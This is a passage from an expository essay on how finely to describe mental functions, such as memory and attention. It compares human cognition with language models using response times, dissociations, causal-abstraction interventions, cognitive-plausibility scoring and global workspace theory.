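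Brain scans can also suggest lumping abilities together. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, describes an analysis in which Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues compared studies of several abilities connected with controlling one's thoughts and actions. Choosing a response had its own pattern of brain activity, but they found no clear distinction between working memory, holding back a response and cognitive control in general. They suggested that these three might be one function, but acknowledged that the data were noisy. Even if they are right about the brain, someone who wants to predict how many digits a person can repeat still needs a category for memory.

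Lumping can go too far even for neuroscientists. Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed "sensorimotor integration" as a single label for the function of a brain region that is active when people read words, identify animals by sight and handle visual or tactile information. Critics complained that the label was too broad to explain anything, like replacing "red" with "coloured" in the pigeon example.

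### Two dilemmas about cognitive kinds

Clark and Chalmers had claimed that a notion of belief broad enough to cover Otto would be closer to a natural kind. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, answers with a dilemma about memory. A fine-grained description of memory excludes notebooks. A coarse one includes them, but the category then explains too little to be a natural kind, as he had already argued about generic memory. He uses "natural kind" to mean only a category that successful sciences use in their explanations.

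In *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, Wheeler (2015) reports Rupert's comparison with "Bell Labs research", a handy label for everything invented at Bell Labs that doesn't imply the inventions have anything deeper in common. Rupert distinguishes real kinds from handy labels by looking at how scientists extend their models. If they can explain a new case by adding a term to an existing model or adjusting a number in it, that case belongs to the same kind as the old one.

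Signers pass this test easily, since a model of rehearsal would apply to them with only signs substituted for speech sounds. A notebook probably fails, since so little of the model would apply to it. A Martian with a sufficiently different mechanism would also fail. Rupert accepts that such a Martian has no memories, if "memory" is the name of a natural kind.

Supporters of extended minds can refuse to accept this, but Wheeler points out that they then face a second dilemma. To exclude Sprevak's Mayan calendar program from the mind, they seem to have to give up either the parity principle or the claim that the Martian has a memory. Wheeler again replies that the program is too unconnected to be part of anyone's mind.

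Wheeler answers Rupert's dilemma with a different example, taken from William Bechtel, who has described how people might do logic or mathematics by combining a pattern-recognising network in the brain with symbols on paper. The network doesn't need to contain all the structure of a proof, because the written symbols supply some of it. Wheeler treats the brain and the paper together as a physical symbol system, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's term for a physical system that automatically combines and manipulates symbols according to their structure. We can study such a system at a fine grain by looking at how it does arithmetic in particular. At a coarse grain, systems for arithmetic, logic and language share enough causes to pass Rupert's test. Wheeler concludes that there are extended cognitive kinds at both grains.

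Wheeler has to assume that a physical symbol system is enough for some kinds of thinking, and that the paper used for arithmetic is part of the system and not just a tool it uses. Bechtel seems to place the thinking inside the person. Even if Wheeler is right about arithmetic, it doesn't follow that Otto's notebook is memory, because Otto looks up an address and goes there, which involves very little manipulation of symbols. The arithmetic example makes it more plausible that a coarse category can be a natural kind, but memory might still not be one.

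Rupert has another argument for preferring detailed models. Otto's trip to the museum has two equally coarse explanations. One is that he believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street. The other is that he wanted to check his notes, read the address and only then believed it. Both predict that he will get there. Rupert thinks that when coarse models don't settle a choice like this, and a more detailed model accounts for more of people's behaviour, we should use the detailed model to decide what exists.

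This is compatible with Yablo's advice, though it sounds like the opposite. If a detailed model predicts more, coarsening it makes prediction worse, so by the rule we should stop. The two give different answers only if we disagree about what to predict. "Otto has the address" is enough to predict where he will go, but not how he would do in an experiment with word pairs.

A detailed role doesn't have to be chauvinist either. Rupert's example is a system that locates the source of a sound using the distance between two receptors. This role is quite specific, and scientists had to discover that the distance matters, but the receptors could be a person's ears or a robot's microphones.

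### Describing whole people

Dewhurst thinks much of the worry about matching mental terms to the brain comes from misunderstanding what everyday terms are for. When we say that someone believes the shop is open, we mean that she is likely to act as though it is, and when we call someone brave, we mean that he tends to behave bravely. In Dewhurst's view, these are coarse descriptions of whole people, and we don't use them to name mechanisms in the brain.

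If Dewhurst is right, everyday terms don't have to match the grain of a brain map. A man who says his grandmother has a good memory is not wrong just because neuroscientists have divided memory into several systems. Dewhurst disagrees both with people who hope neuroscientists will find beliefs and memories in the brain much as we ordinarily describe them, and with people who want to replace these words if they don't. Both groups assume that everyday descriptions were meant to be theories of the brain. Dewhurst draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that there are real patterns in how people behave, which we can see only by ignoring the underlying details.

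This account counts Block's Martians as believers because they behave just as believers do. It also counts the robot run by little men, and a lookup machine as long as its book still has entries to use. It is therefore open to the charge of liberalism, though that may not matter if we only want to predict what the robot will do next.

Still, even in everyday life, people sometimes care how a thing gets done. An actor who hears his lines through an earpiece has not remembered them, though the audience can't tell. Dewhurst could reply that this actor has different dispositions from one who learned the part, because he would fall silent if the battery died. That is a good reply, but it makes the everyday description finer-grained than it first appeared, because we now need to consider what the actor would do if someone interfered with the equipment.

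### Does it depend on who asks?

Whether someone has a mental faculty can't simply depend on who is asking, but it seems to if our purposes determine the grain. Suppose H.M. takes up the piano. His neurologist says that he has lost his memory, while his piano teacher, who hears him improve from week to week, says that his memory is fine. Given their different purposes, both seem to be right.

The simplest reply is that the claim itself fixes the purpose. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, observe that a "why" question can have several correct answers, because what someone is asking depends partly on context. The meaning of "memory" in "H.M. has a memory" also depends on context. The neurologist is talking about retaining new facts, which H.M. can't do, and the teacher is talking about retaining new skills, which he can. Their purposes affect which claim they make. Once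 the claim is clear, it is true whoever makes it, because its truth depends only on H.M.'s brain and behaviour.

I think this reply removes most of the paradox, but only if people keep to the claim they started with, and they can switch claims without noticing. After hearing H.M. improve, the teacher might conclude that his memory works and expect him to recall last week's conversation. The evidence was about skills and the conclusion is about events, but the teacher could miss the difference because the word "memory" covers both.

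Another reply is that several grains can be correct at once. Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, points out that "metal" is as genuine a category as "aluminium", even though it is broader. He describes functions as having an adjustable resolution. At a low resolution, pen marks, screens and vocal cords can all share the function of presenting words to people. At a higher resolution, we can separate words that people see from words that they hear, and at a higher one still, we can pick out displays that form words from pixels. Memory researchers may also need to accept more than one grain. According to *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, the debate over whether remembering and imagining are the same kind of process is probably several debates, in which people risk talking past each other.

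We can accept several grains and still reject some groupings. Putnam's labels for the states of his rock, for example, couldn't be used to predict what it would do next. Onishi and Serpico doubt that we should call even the groupings that track real causes equally natural. Some disagreements also remain after everyone has agreed on a grain. If one psychologist says that items fade from short-term memory and another says that new items push them out, they can't both be right about the same items.

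The last reply is that sharing a role is a matter of degree. We could then say that a signer's short-term memory is very like a speaker's, that a notebook is much less like it, and that there is no further fact about where the boundary lies. This seems right for many borderline cases, but the comparison still depends on our purposes, because someone has to decide how much each similarity counts.

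Suppose one device holds only a few items and loses old ones as new ones arrive, but has no connection to reasoning. Another has unlimited room and never loses anything, but supplies material for reasoning. If the three features count equally, the first device scores two-thirds and the second one-third. If the link to reasoning counts for three-fifths and the other features for one-fifth each, the first scores two-fifths and the second three-fifths. Someone studying forgetting might reasonably choose the equal weights, and someone studying problem-solving might choose the others. Rupert's test offers a less arbitrary measure, since we could ask how much of a working model we would have to change to fit each device. But a model of forgetting and a model of problem-solving could still rank the devices differently.

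## Tests for whether two systems share a role

After choosing a grain, a researcher must test whether a system fits the description at that grain. Watching what the system does may be enough for a coarse description, but a finer one includes steps that nobody can see from outside. Researchers look for evidence of these steps by timing the system, damaging it, swapping values inside it or scoring it against a list of requirements.

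### Response times and errors

Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires two systems to produce the same results by running the same algorithm on the same basic operations. A basic operation is a step that a system carries out without following any smaller steps in its algorithm. Suppose one librarian sorts cards by comparing two at a time, while a colleague can look at four cards and see at once which comes first. Both put the cards in order, but their basic operations differ, so they are not strongly equivalent.

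Strong equivalence therefore sets the grain at the level of basic operations. The systems must match down to that level, but they can carry out each operation with different hardware. A laptop and the first librarian could be strongly equivalent even though one uses transistors to compare names and the other uses neurons.

Because nobody can watch the steps in a person's head, Pylyshyn relied on indirect evidence, mainly response times and errors. If two systems are strongly equivalent, problems that require more steps from one should also require more from the other. The laptop may be a million times faster than the librarian, but its response times should rise and fall across problems in the same pattern.

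The best-known experiment of this kind is Saul Sternberg's study of memory scanning, published in 1966. He showed people a list of one to six digits, waited a couple of seconds and then showed them a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it hadn't. Their response times rose in a straight line as the list got longer:

response time ≈ 397 + 38n milliseconds

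where n is the number of digits on the list. People took about 435 milliseconds with one digit and 625 with six. The 397 milliseconds cover whatever happens once per trial, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. Sternberg interpreted the slope, 38 milliseconds per item, as the time it takes to compare the test digit with one remembered digit.

The slope also suggests when the search stops. Someone who stopped at the first match would need (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average to find a digit that was on a list of n digits, or 3.5 for a list of six. They would need all six comparisons to establish that a digit was missing. The slope for "yes" answers should then be half the slope for "no" answers. Sternberg found that the two slopes were about the same, and concluded that people compare the test digit with the whole list even after finding a match. This could be quicker than stopping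 at the first match if checking for a match takes longer than making a comparison, because a person who searches the whole list checks only once, at the end.

Sternberg's interpretation assumes that people make one comparison at a time. James Townsend later showed that parallel processes can produce the same response times. Suppose someone compares the test digit with all six remembered digits at once, but divides a fixed capacity among them, so each comparison runs at a sixth of full speed. All six finish after 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, the same total time as making them in turn. The straight line counts against some algorithms, such as one that finds any digit equally fast however long the list is, but several others fit it.

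Pylyshyn himself warned that response times may reflect what people know rather than their basic operations. In experiments on mental imagery, people who had memorised a map took longer to shift their attention between places further apart on it. Some psychologists inferred that the mind scans something like an inner picture. Pylyshyn replied that people may just be acting out what they know about real maps, on which longer journeys take more time. When he and a colleague asked people only for the direction from one place to another, distance no longer affected how long they took to answer. He argued that a basic operation should not change with a person's beliefs or aims, so an effect that disappears when the instructions change is poor evidence about basic operations.

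Errors can also show how a system stores information. People who read a list of letters and later write it down tend to confuse letters that sound alike, such as B and V, which suggests that they stored the letters as sounds. But an engineer can imitate the evidence, as with Otto's implant. For example, a device that finds any digit instantly could wait 38 milliseconds per item before answering.

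Response times are particularly hard to interpret for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A standard model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it takes about as long to produce "yes" after a hard question as after an easy one. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that these models write more on problems that take people longer. This coarse-grained match suggests that the same problems are hard for both, but nobody has shown that a word the model writes corresponds to any basic operation in a person.

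### Damage that affects one ability and not another

A dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, as when H.M. could no longer retain new facts but could still learn skills. A dissociation in one direction is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because mild damage to one shared mechanism might impair only the harder of two tasks. The evidence is better if damage somewhere else impairs the second ability and spares the first.

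Many neuroscientists believe that the human brain's language network is separate from its networks for several kinds of reasoning. Nobody builds these divisions into ordinary language models, but training might produce them. Researchers can test for them by changing the values of chosen components while a model runs. These changes are far more precise than the damage from a stroke, and they can be undone.

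Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared two groups of tasks. Form tasks require producing correct language, such as continuing "the keys on the cabinet" with "are". Use tasks require doing something with language, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which box contains an apple. For each task, they searched five models for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task by itself. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the values outside the circuit with those from a sentence with a different answer, such as "the key on the cabinet". If the model still rated "are" as more likely than "is", the circuit was enough to produce the right answer. They kept the smallest circuit their method could find that preserved at least 85% of the model's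 performance.

They then measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. If all the form tasks relied on one separate network, their circuits should have overlapped a lot with each other and hardly at all with those for use tasks. The closest match, at 0.43, was between finding a country's capital and finding the country from its capital.

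Hanna and colleagues got a different result with another measure, for which they used each task's circuit to perform the other tasks. They scored performance on a scale from 0 for a model with all its values corrupted to 1 for the intact model. The median score was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between use tasks. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the median was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. All these scores are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the form tasks formed a separate group. They consider this a legitimate measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the components that matter more.

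They also repeated the analysis with whole components and then with individual neurons, the simple numerical units in a model, instead of connections. Overlap still provided no evidence of a single region for linguistic form. The separation in what circuits could perform was clearer at both grains than it had been for connections. So whether these models have a distinct capacity for linguistic form depends partly on the measure and partly on the grain.

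Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper separation in a larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models they tested had between 24 and 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 2 to 8 billion in the earlier study. For each task, the researchers estimated which neurons mattered most to the answer and selected the top 0.1%.

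The overlap between two tasks' top neurons, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. If every task had 1,000 top neurons, two tasks would share about 229 within a domain and 58 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only about one, so the domains are far from completely separate.

Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task, such as adding two numbers, and changed their values while the model attempted a different task. They gave those neurons the values they would have had for a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they didn't.

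| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in the same domain also look alike, which could explain the divisions. Social problems mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, with two solved examples before the question. To check this, Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, although it could represent the meanings of the words. This suggests that the finer divisions come from solving the problems. But GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models, so it may also have represented the subject matter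 less well. A more direct check, which controlled for similarity of meaning between prompts, also indicated that vocabulary was not the whole explanation.

The comparison with the brain is less direct than the comparison among tasks, because Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain according to the brain network they expected it to use. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner.

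The two studies examined different models at different grains, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Han and colleagues used "neuron" for units inside one kind of component, while Hanna and colleagues used it for single numbers in a component's output. Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits also covered much more than 0.1% of the model.

Both studies rely on the assumption that separate abilities depend on separate parts, but damage can sometimes impair one ability and spare another even when both use the same network. A dissociation also shows only where the boundaries between abilities lie, not how each ability works. If two companies each have separate offices for sales and accounts, a flood in the accounts office will stop the invoices but not the sales at either company, even if the two keep their accounts by quite different methods.

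### Swapping one value for another

To find out how a single ability works, researchers can change a value inside a system and check whether the effect is the one their hypothesis predicts. Suppose a neural network adds three numbers, x, y and z. It might add them all at once, or it might work out x + y first and then add z. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain a method for telling which. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold x + y, and then:

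1. runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and records the value at that place, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9;
2. runs the network on 1, 2, 3, but replaces the value at that place with the recorded one and lets the network finish.

Without the swap, the network would output 6. If the chosen place holds the partial sum, the network should now add 9 to 3 and output 12.

This method rests on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model correspond to interventions on a more detailed system, with matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

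τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed system, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on L. The map ω translates i into an intervention on H, and τ translates states of L into states of H. Intervening on the detailed system, letting it run and translating the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the simple model and running that. This condition extends the requirement on the maps between Marr's levels, which had to fit what a system does when left alone, to what it does under intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard present the condition as a way to make Chalmers's account of implementation more precise.

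One successful swap is weak evidence that a place holds x + y. In the example, a place that held y + z would also lead to 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, and so would a place that held x + z, because (4 + 6) + 2 = 12. Taking the recorded value from 4, 5, 9 instead distinguishes the hypotheses, because a place that held x + y would still lead to 12, but the other two would lead to 15.

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. A place that held x + y would score 100%. If the place held y + z instead, the outputs would match only when x − z was the same in both inputs. That happens in 67,000 of the million pairs, so the score would be 6.7%.

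A network can match an algorithm's outputs on every input and still be organised differently inside. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm proposed for it has two internal variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, which makes 32 swaps of internal values. Six of these swaps produced the wrong output, for a score of 26/32 (81.25%).

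The method has also given positive results on harder tasks. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". One, based on the language model BERT, was right about 88% of the time, and its internal values partly matched an algorithm that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. The other was right about 46% of the time and did not match the algorithm.

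A high score is stronger evidence when the hypothesis is harder to satisfy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several hypotheses about how GPT-2 adds three numbers from 1 to 10. The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 finishes adding in its first layer. If a swap carries over everything about the second problem, GPT-2 will produce that problem's answer whether or not it has added anything yet. The hypotheses about partial sums are harder to satisfy because they require the network to combine information from both problems.

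### Matching any network to any algorithm

A partial sum may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which redescribes the network's values before a swap and translates them back afterwards. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the map is a rotation, which is like turning the axes of a graph until a diagonal line lies along one of them. Researchers train the map on examples to maximize the accuracy score.

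Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be anything at all. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that does the task. Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. One is that every input leaves the network in a different internal state. The other is that, in each layer, some internal state leads to each possible output. An unrestricted map can then use the internal state to identify the input, do the algorithm's work itself, and choose whichever state leads to the output that the algorithm requires. Putnam's labels for his rock did the same kind of work, though this result covers interventions too. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough parts in the right order to pair with the algorithm's steps,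 and that the network does the task correctly.)

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They gave language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible enough map, models with random, untrained weights scored 100% on sentences not used to train the map. Such maps also aligned the algorithm with two small models that never learned the task. With maps limited to rotations, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect score.

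One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, but this is safe only if networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. A restricted map may miss something that the network computes, while a flexible one may supply the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers could also penalise complicated maps, or compare each score with an untrained network's score. Similar proposals came up in an earlier debate about probes, which are programs trained to read information from a network's internal states, but researchers never settled how complicated a probe should be.

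Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. For example, a researcher could train a map on sums of small numbers and then test it on sums of larger ones. A map that only records which state leads to which answer should fail. This seems a good test if the new cases are different enough. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences, but these were of the same kind as the training sentences.

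Another restriction is to require a separate group of low-level parts for each variable in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where a network represents each variable. Chalmers set a similar requirement when he asked for distinct regions. But if a map has already redescribed the network, the groups consist of redescribed values, so the choice of map still matters.

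Even a linear map can make a one-step calculation look like two steps. For example, a network might add x, y and z in a single step. Neuron P holds the total, x + y + z, and the network outputs whatever P holds. Neuron Q holds x + y − z, but nothing else in the network depends on it. Half of P + Q is x + y, and half of P − Q is z, so a linear map can redescribe the two neurons as holding "x + y" and "z".

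With inputs 1, 2, 3, P is 6 and Q is 0, which the map converts to 3 and 3. Replacing the first 3 with 9, the corresponding value for inputs 4, 5, 6, and converting back gives P = 12 and Q = 6. The network then outputs 12, as the two-step hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so the score is 100%, even though the network never adds z to a partial sum.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a similar case in language. They imagine adding an idle neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. A map can combine this neuron with whatever controls the choice between "is" and "are". Swaps then make the model appear to use "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", a rule it never follows. In experiments, they found such spurious features for grammatical agreement and two-digit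 addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high score is necessary for a real match but not sufficient.

Some researchers don't think such maps are mistaken. Responding to an earlier version of the objection, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention that uses idle directions in a network is not inherently wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard also allow more than one way of dividing a system into variables. They describe a logic circuit that computes its output directly from all four inputs, and show how to redescribe it, without losing any information, as a circuit that first compares the inputs in pairs. Someone who calls the network with P and Q a one-step adder is treating its neurons as the real parts, while someone who calls it a two-step adder is treating the redescribed values as equally real. More swaps of the same kind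 would not settle this disagreement, because both descriptions predict the same results.

### Scoring a system against a checklist

The other tests examine one kind of evidence at a time. The Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto proposed in 2021, combines several to rank artificial systems by how closely they resemble the minds or brains they model. It has three criteria:

- The functional/structural ratio compares how far a system merely reproduces human results with how far it reproduces the human mechanism.
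- Generality is the range of abilities that the system covers.
- Performance match covers errors and response times as well as correct answers.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) turns the ratio into a formula and applies it to programs that handle analogies and metaphors, including several language models. It takes six requirements from two psychological theories. Four come from a theory that people understand an analogy by matching relations, as when someone compares electrons in a circuit to passengers in a subway tunnel. One of the four is that each thing on one side matches at most one thing on the other. The other two come from a theory that treats "my lawyer is a shark" as putting the lawyer in a category of vicious, aggressive beings.

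Each requirement has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A system gets a score sᵢ of 1 if it implements the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Then

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

where the 0.01 only prevents division by zero. With equal weights, a program that met four of the six requirements would have S = 0.667 and a ratio of about 0.49. A program that met two would have a ratio of about 1.94. A lower ratio means a closer match to the theories.

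The choice of weights affects the result, just as it did for Chandaria and colleagues' levels. A more specific problem is that the two theories give competing accounts of metaphor. Donvito and Lieto use both because evidence supports each, and they think it would be wrong to judge every program by one theory. But if people work only as the first theory describes, a perfect copy of a human mind would meet four requirements and get the same 0.49 as the program above. A program written to satisfy both theories would score better than the copy.

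The grid also uses "functional" more narrowly than most functionalists do. Donvito and Lieto call a system functional when it produces the right outputs by any means, and structural when its internal workings match. But a functional role includes relations among internal states, so it covers many internal workings. For example, the rule that each thing matches at most one other describes a step in a procedure that a computer could follow as well as a brain. Much of what the grid counts as structure is therefore function described at a finer grain.

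Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, used the grid as part of a wider framework, LAPITHS, to criticise claims about a model named Centaur. Centaur's developers took an existing language model and trained it further on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. The model predicts human choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object to inferring a human-like mechanism from a system's human-like results, which they call the ascription fallacy. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, for example, but the way a bird flaps its wings doesn't explain how an aeroplane flies.

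To support this, Da Pelo and colleagues examined a task in which a person's first choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, and a second choice in either situation may bring a reward. The task was designed to reveal how people decide, because after an unusual outcome, someone who simply repeats rewarded choices tends to act differently from someone who plans ahead. The researchers gave other language models a description of the task without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's extra training also matched recordings of human brain activity to a similar degree.

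These results undermine the argument that Centaur's success shows a special resemblance to people. They are weaker evidence that Centaur lacks any human mechanism, since all the models compared are language models and might share some relevant mechanism. To rule that out, researchers would have to examine the models' internal steps, for instance by swapping values.

Da Pelo and colleagues accept that nobody can demand a match in every respect. They quote Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that a model with no restrictions could be any Turing machine, while a model with every possible restriction would be a whole human being. They infer that the key issue is finding the right level of description and imposing requirements there. But the grid has no procedure for finding that level, so someone has to choose the requirements before the scoring starts.

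### Passing a test and having the faculty

Suppose two devices each hold a few digits, lose old ones as new ones arrive, and supply material for reasoning. One takes 38 milliseconds longer to answer for each extra digit, like Sternberg's subjects, while the other answers equally fast whatever the length of the list. This difference in timing shows that they use different procedures. Both devices have short-term memory if its role is only to hold, replace and supply items, but the second lacks it if the role also includes searching through a list. We could not determine which role is right by timing the devices further.

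Data about people can help a little. In 1972 Patrick Cavanagh collected results from many experiments like Sternberg's and found that the slope depends on the material, at about 33 milliseconds per item for digits and 73 for nonsense syllables. So the exact slope probably doesn't belong in the role, for the same reason that the exact number of digits a bilingual person recalls doesn't. But this argument assumes that a person uses the same faculty for both materials, and that assumption did not come from the response times.

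Han and colleagues suggest another way to use tests as evidence about which details matter. If brains and language models both develop separate parts for different kinds of reasoning, despite their different histories, the separation may be a general principle of intelligent systems rather than an accident of biology. We would then have reason to expect it in the next system we examine, but that would not make it part of what reasoning is. Similarly, bats and birds evolved wings independently because wings are good for flying, but flight doesn't require wings, since balloons fly without them.

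A test can therefore establish whether a system fits a role described at a certain grain, but not whether that grain defines the faculty.

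## Attention and the global workspace in language models

Most language models contain "attention" layers, named for a loose resemblance to human attention. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these models also have a "global workspace". Psychologists had proposed such a workspace to explain how people make information available for speech and reasoning, and the paper tested the resemblance in many experiments. Whether either structure shares the functional role of its human counterpart depends on how finely we describe that role. Whether either could make a model conscious is a separate question.

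### What an attention layer computes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one after another. Attention layers move information between tokens. In the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, they use the formula

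Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the key of each token so far, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps these scores from growing too large. The softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂ and so on into positive weights that add up to 1:

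weightᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose the model is updating "sour" in "The cat left the milk because it was sour" and, for simplicity, attends to only three earlier words, with scores of 2 for "milk", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "left". The exponentials of these scores are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each by their total, about 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the layer would pass on their weighted average, 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30 = 14.2.

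Each layer does several of these calculations in parallel. A part called a head does each one, using its own queries, keys and values. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all.

### What human attention does

Human attention selects among sensations, memories and thoughts. Goals direct it, as when someone looks for a red coat in a crowd, but a salient event such as a loud bang can capture it.

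In the 1950s, Colin Cherry played listeners a different message in each ear and asked them to repeat one aloud. They could do this, but they learned very little from the other message and did not notice when it changed from English to German. Neville Moray later found that about a third of listeners noticed their own name in the message they were ignoring. So trying to follow one voice kept out most of the other message, but not all of it.

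These experiments also show that attention has a limited capacity. So does an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which about half the people counting basketball passes in a film failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

Attention affects both perception and memory. People tend to judge a faint pattern as slightly stronger when they attend to it. Moray played people the same few words up to 35 times in the ear they were ignoring, and they did not recognise the words afterwards.

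### Where the match ends

At a coarse grain, attention is whatever gives some information more weight than other information. An attention head does this when it gives "milk" a weight of 0.67 and "left" a weight of 0.09. But a search engine also does this when it ranks some pages above others, so we learn little from a match at this grain.

A description of attention at a middle grain requires selection under limited capacity, guided by goals. An attention head has a kind of limit, because its weights must add up to 1. If a fourth word also scored 2, the weight on "milk" would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. This constraint limits each word's share of one head's average, but it doesn't limit how many words the layer can process. The layer scores every word, and a word that gets 0.09 from one head may get 0.9 from another.

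A low attention weight also doesn't make the model lose the word. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that all past tokens, even distant ones, are equally available to the attention mechanism. Moray's listeners, by contrast, could not go back to the words they had ignored.

Whether goals guide a head depends on its layer. A head's query comes from the current token's vector, which in the first layer encodes little more than which token it is. If the text begins with the instruction "look for animals", the instruction may receive some of a first-layer head's weight, but it can't change how the head divides the rest. "Milk" will still get e times (about 2.72 times) as much weight as "cat". By a later layer, other heads may have copied information about the instruction into the current token's vector, and the query can then favour "cat".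 A head can therefore take part in selection guided by a goal, but only if other parts of the model supply the goal.

A fine-grained description of attention might include the competition among neurons in visual cortex. Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone recorded from monkey neurons that respond strongly to some objects and weakly to others. They placed one object of each kind in the part of the scene that a neuron responds to. When the monkey attended to the object that evoked the weak response, the neuron fired much less, even though the other object was still in view. A common explanation is that neural responses to different objects suppress one another, and attention biases this competition in favor of the attended object.

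An attention head has no competing neurons of this kind, but its arithmetic is similar. John Reynolds and David Heeger's model of visual attention divides each neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons, much as the softmax divides by a total. So a head partly resembles visual cortex in this detail, even though it doesn't fit parts of the middle description. But visual cortex can't be part of the role of attention in general, because a blind person who follows one of two conversations is paying attention.

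A single attention head, or even a layer, may be too small a unit to compare with human attention. Nobody thinks that one patch of cortex pays attention by itself, so the whole model is a better match for a person. Testing the whole model requires a way to tell what it has selected, and research on a global workspace provides one.

### The role of a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A workspace selects a small amount of information and makes it available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives everyday examples. You don't have access to how your brain adjusts your posture and breathing, but you do have access to a plan about where to go shopping, which you can describe, change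 and use to work out when to leave.

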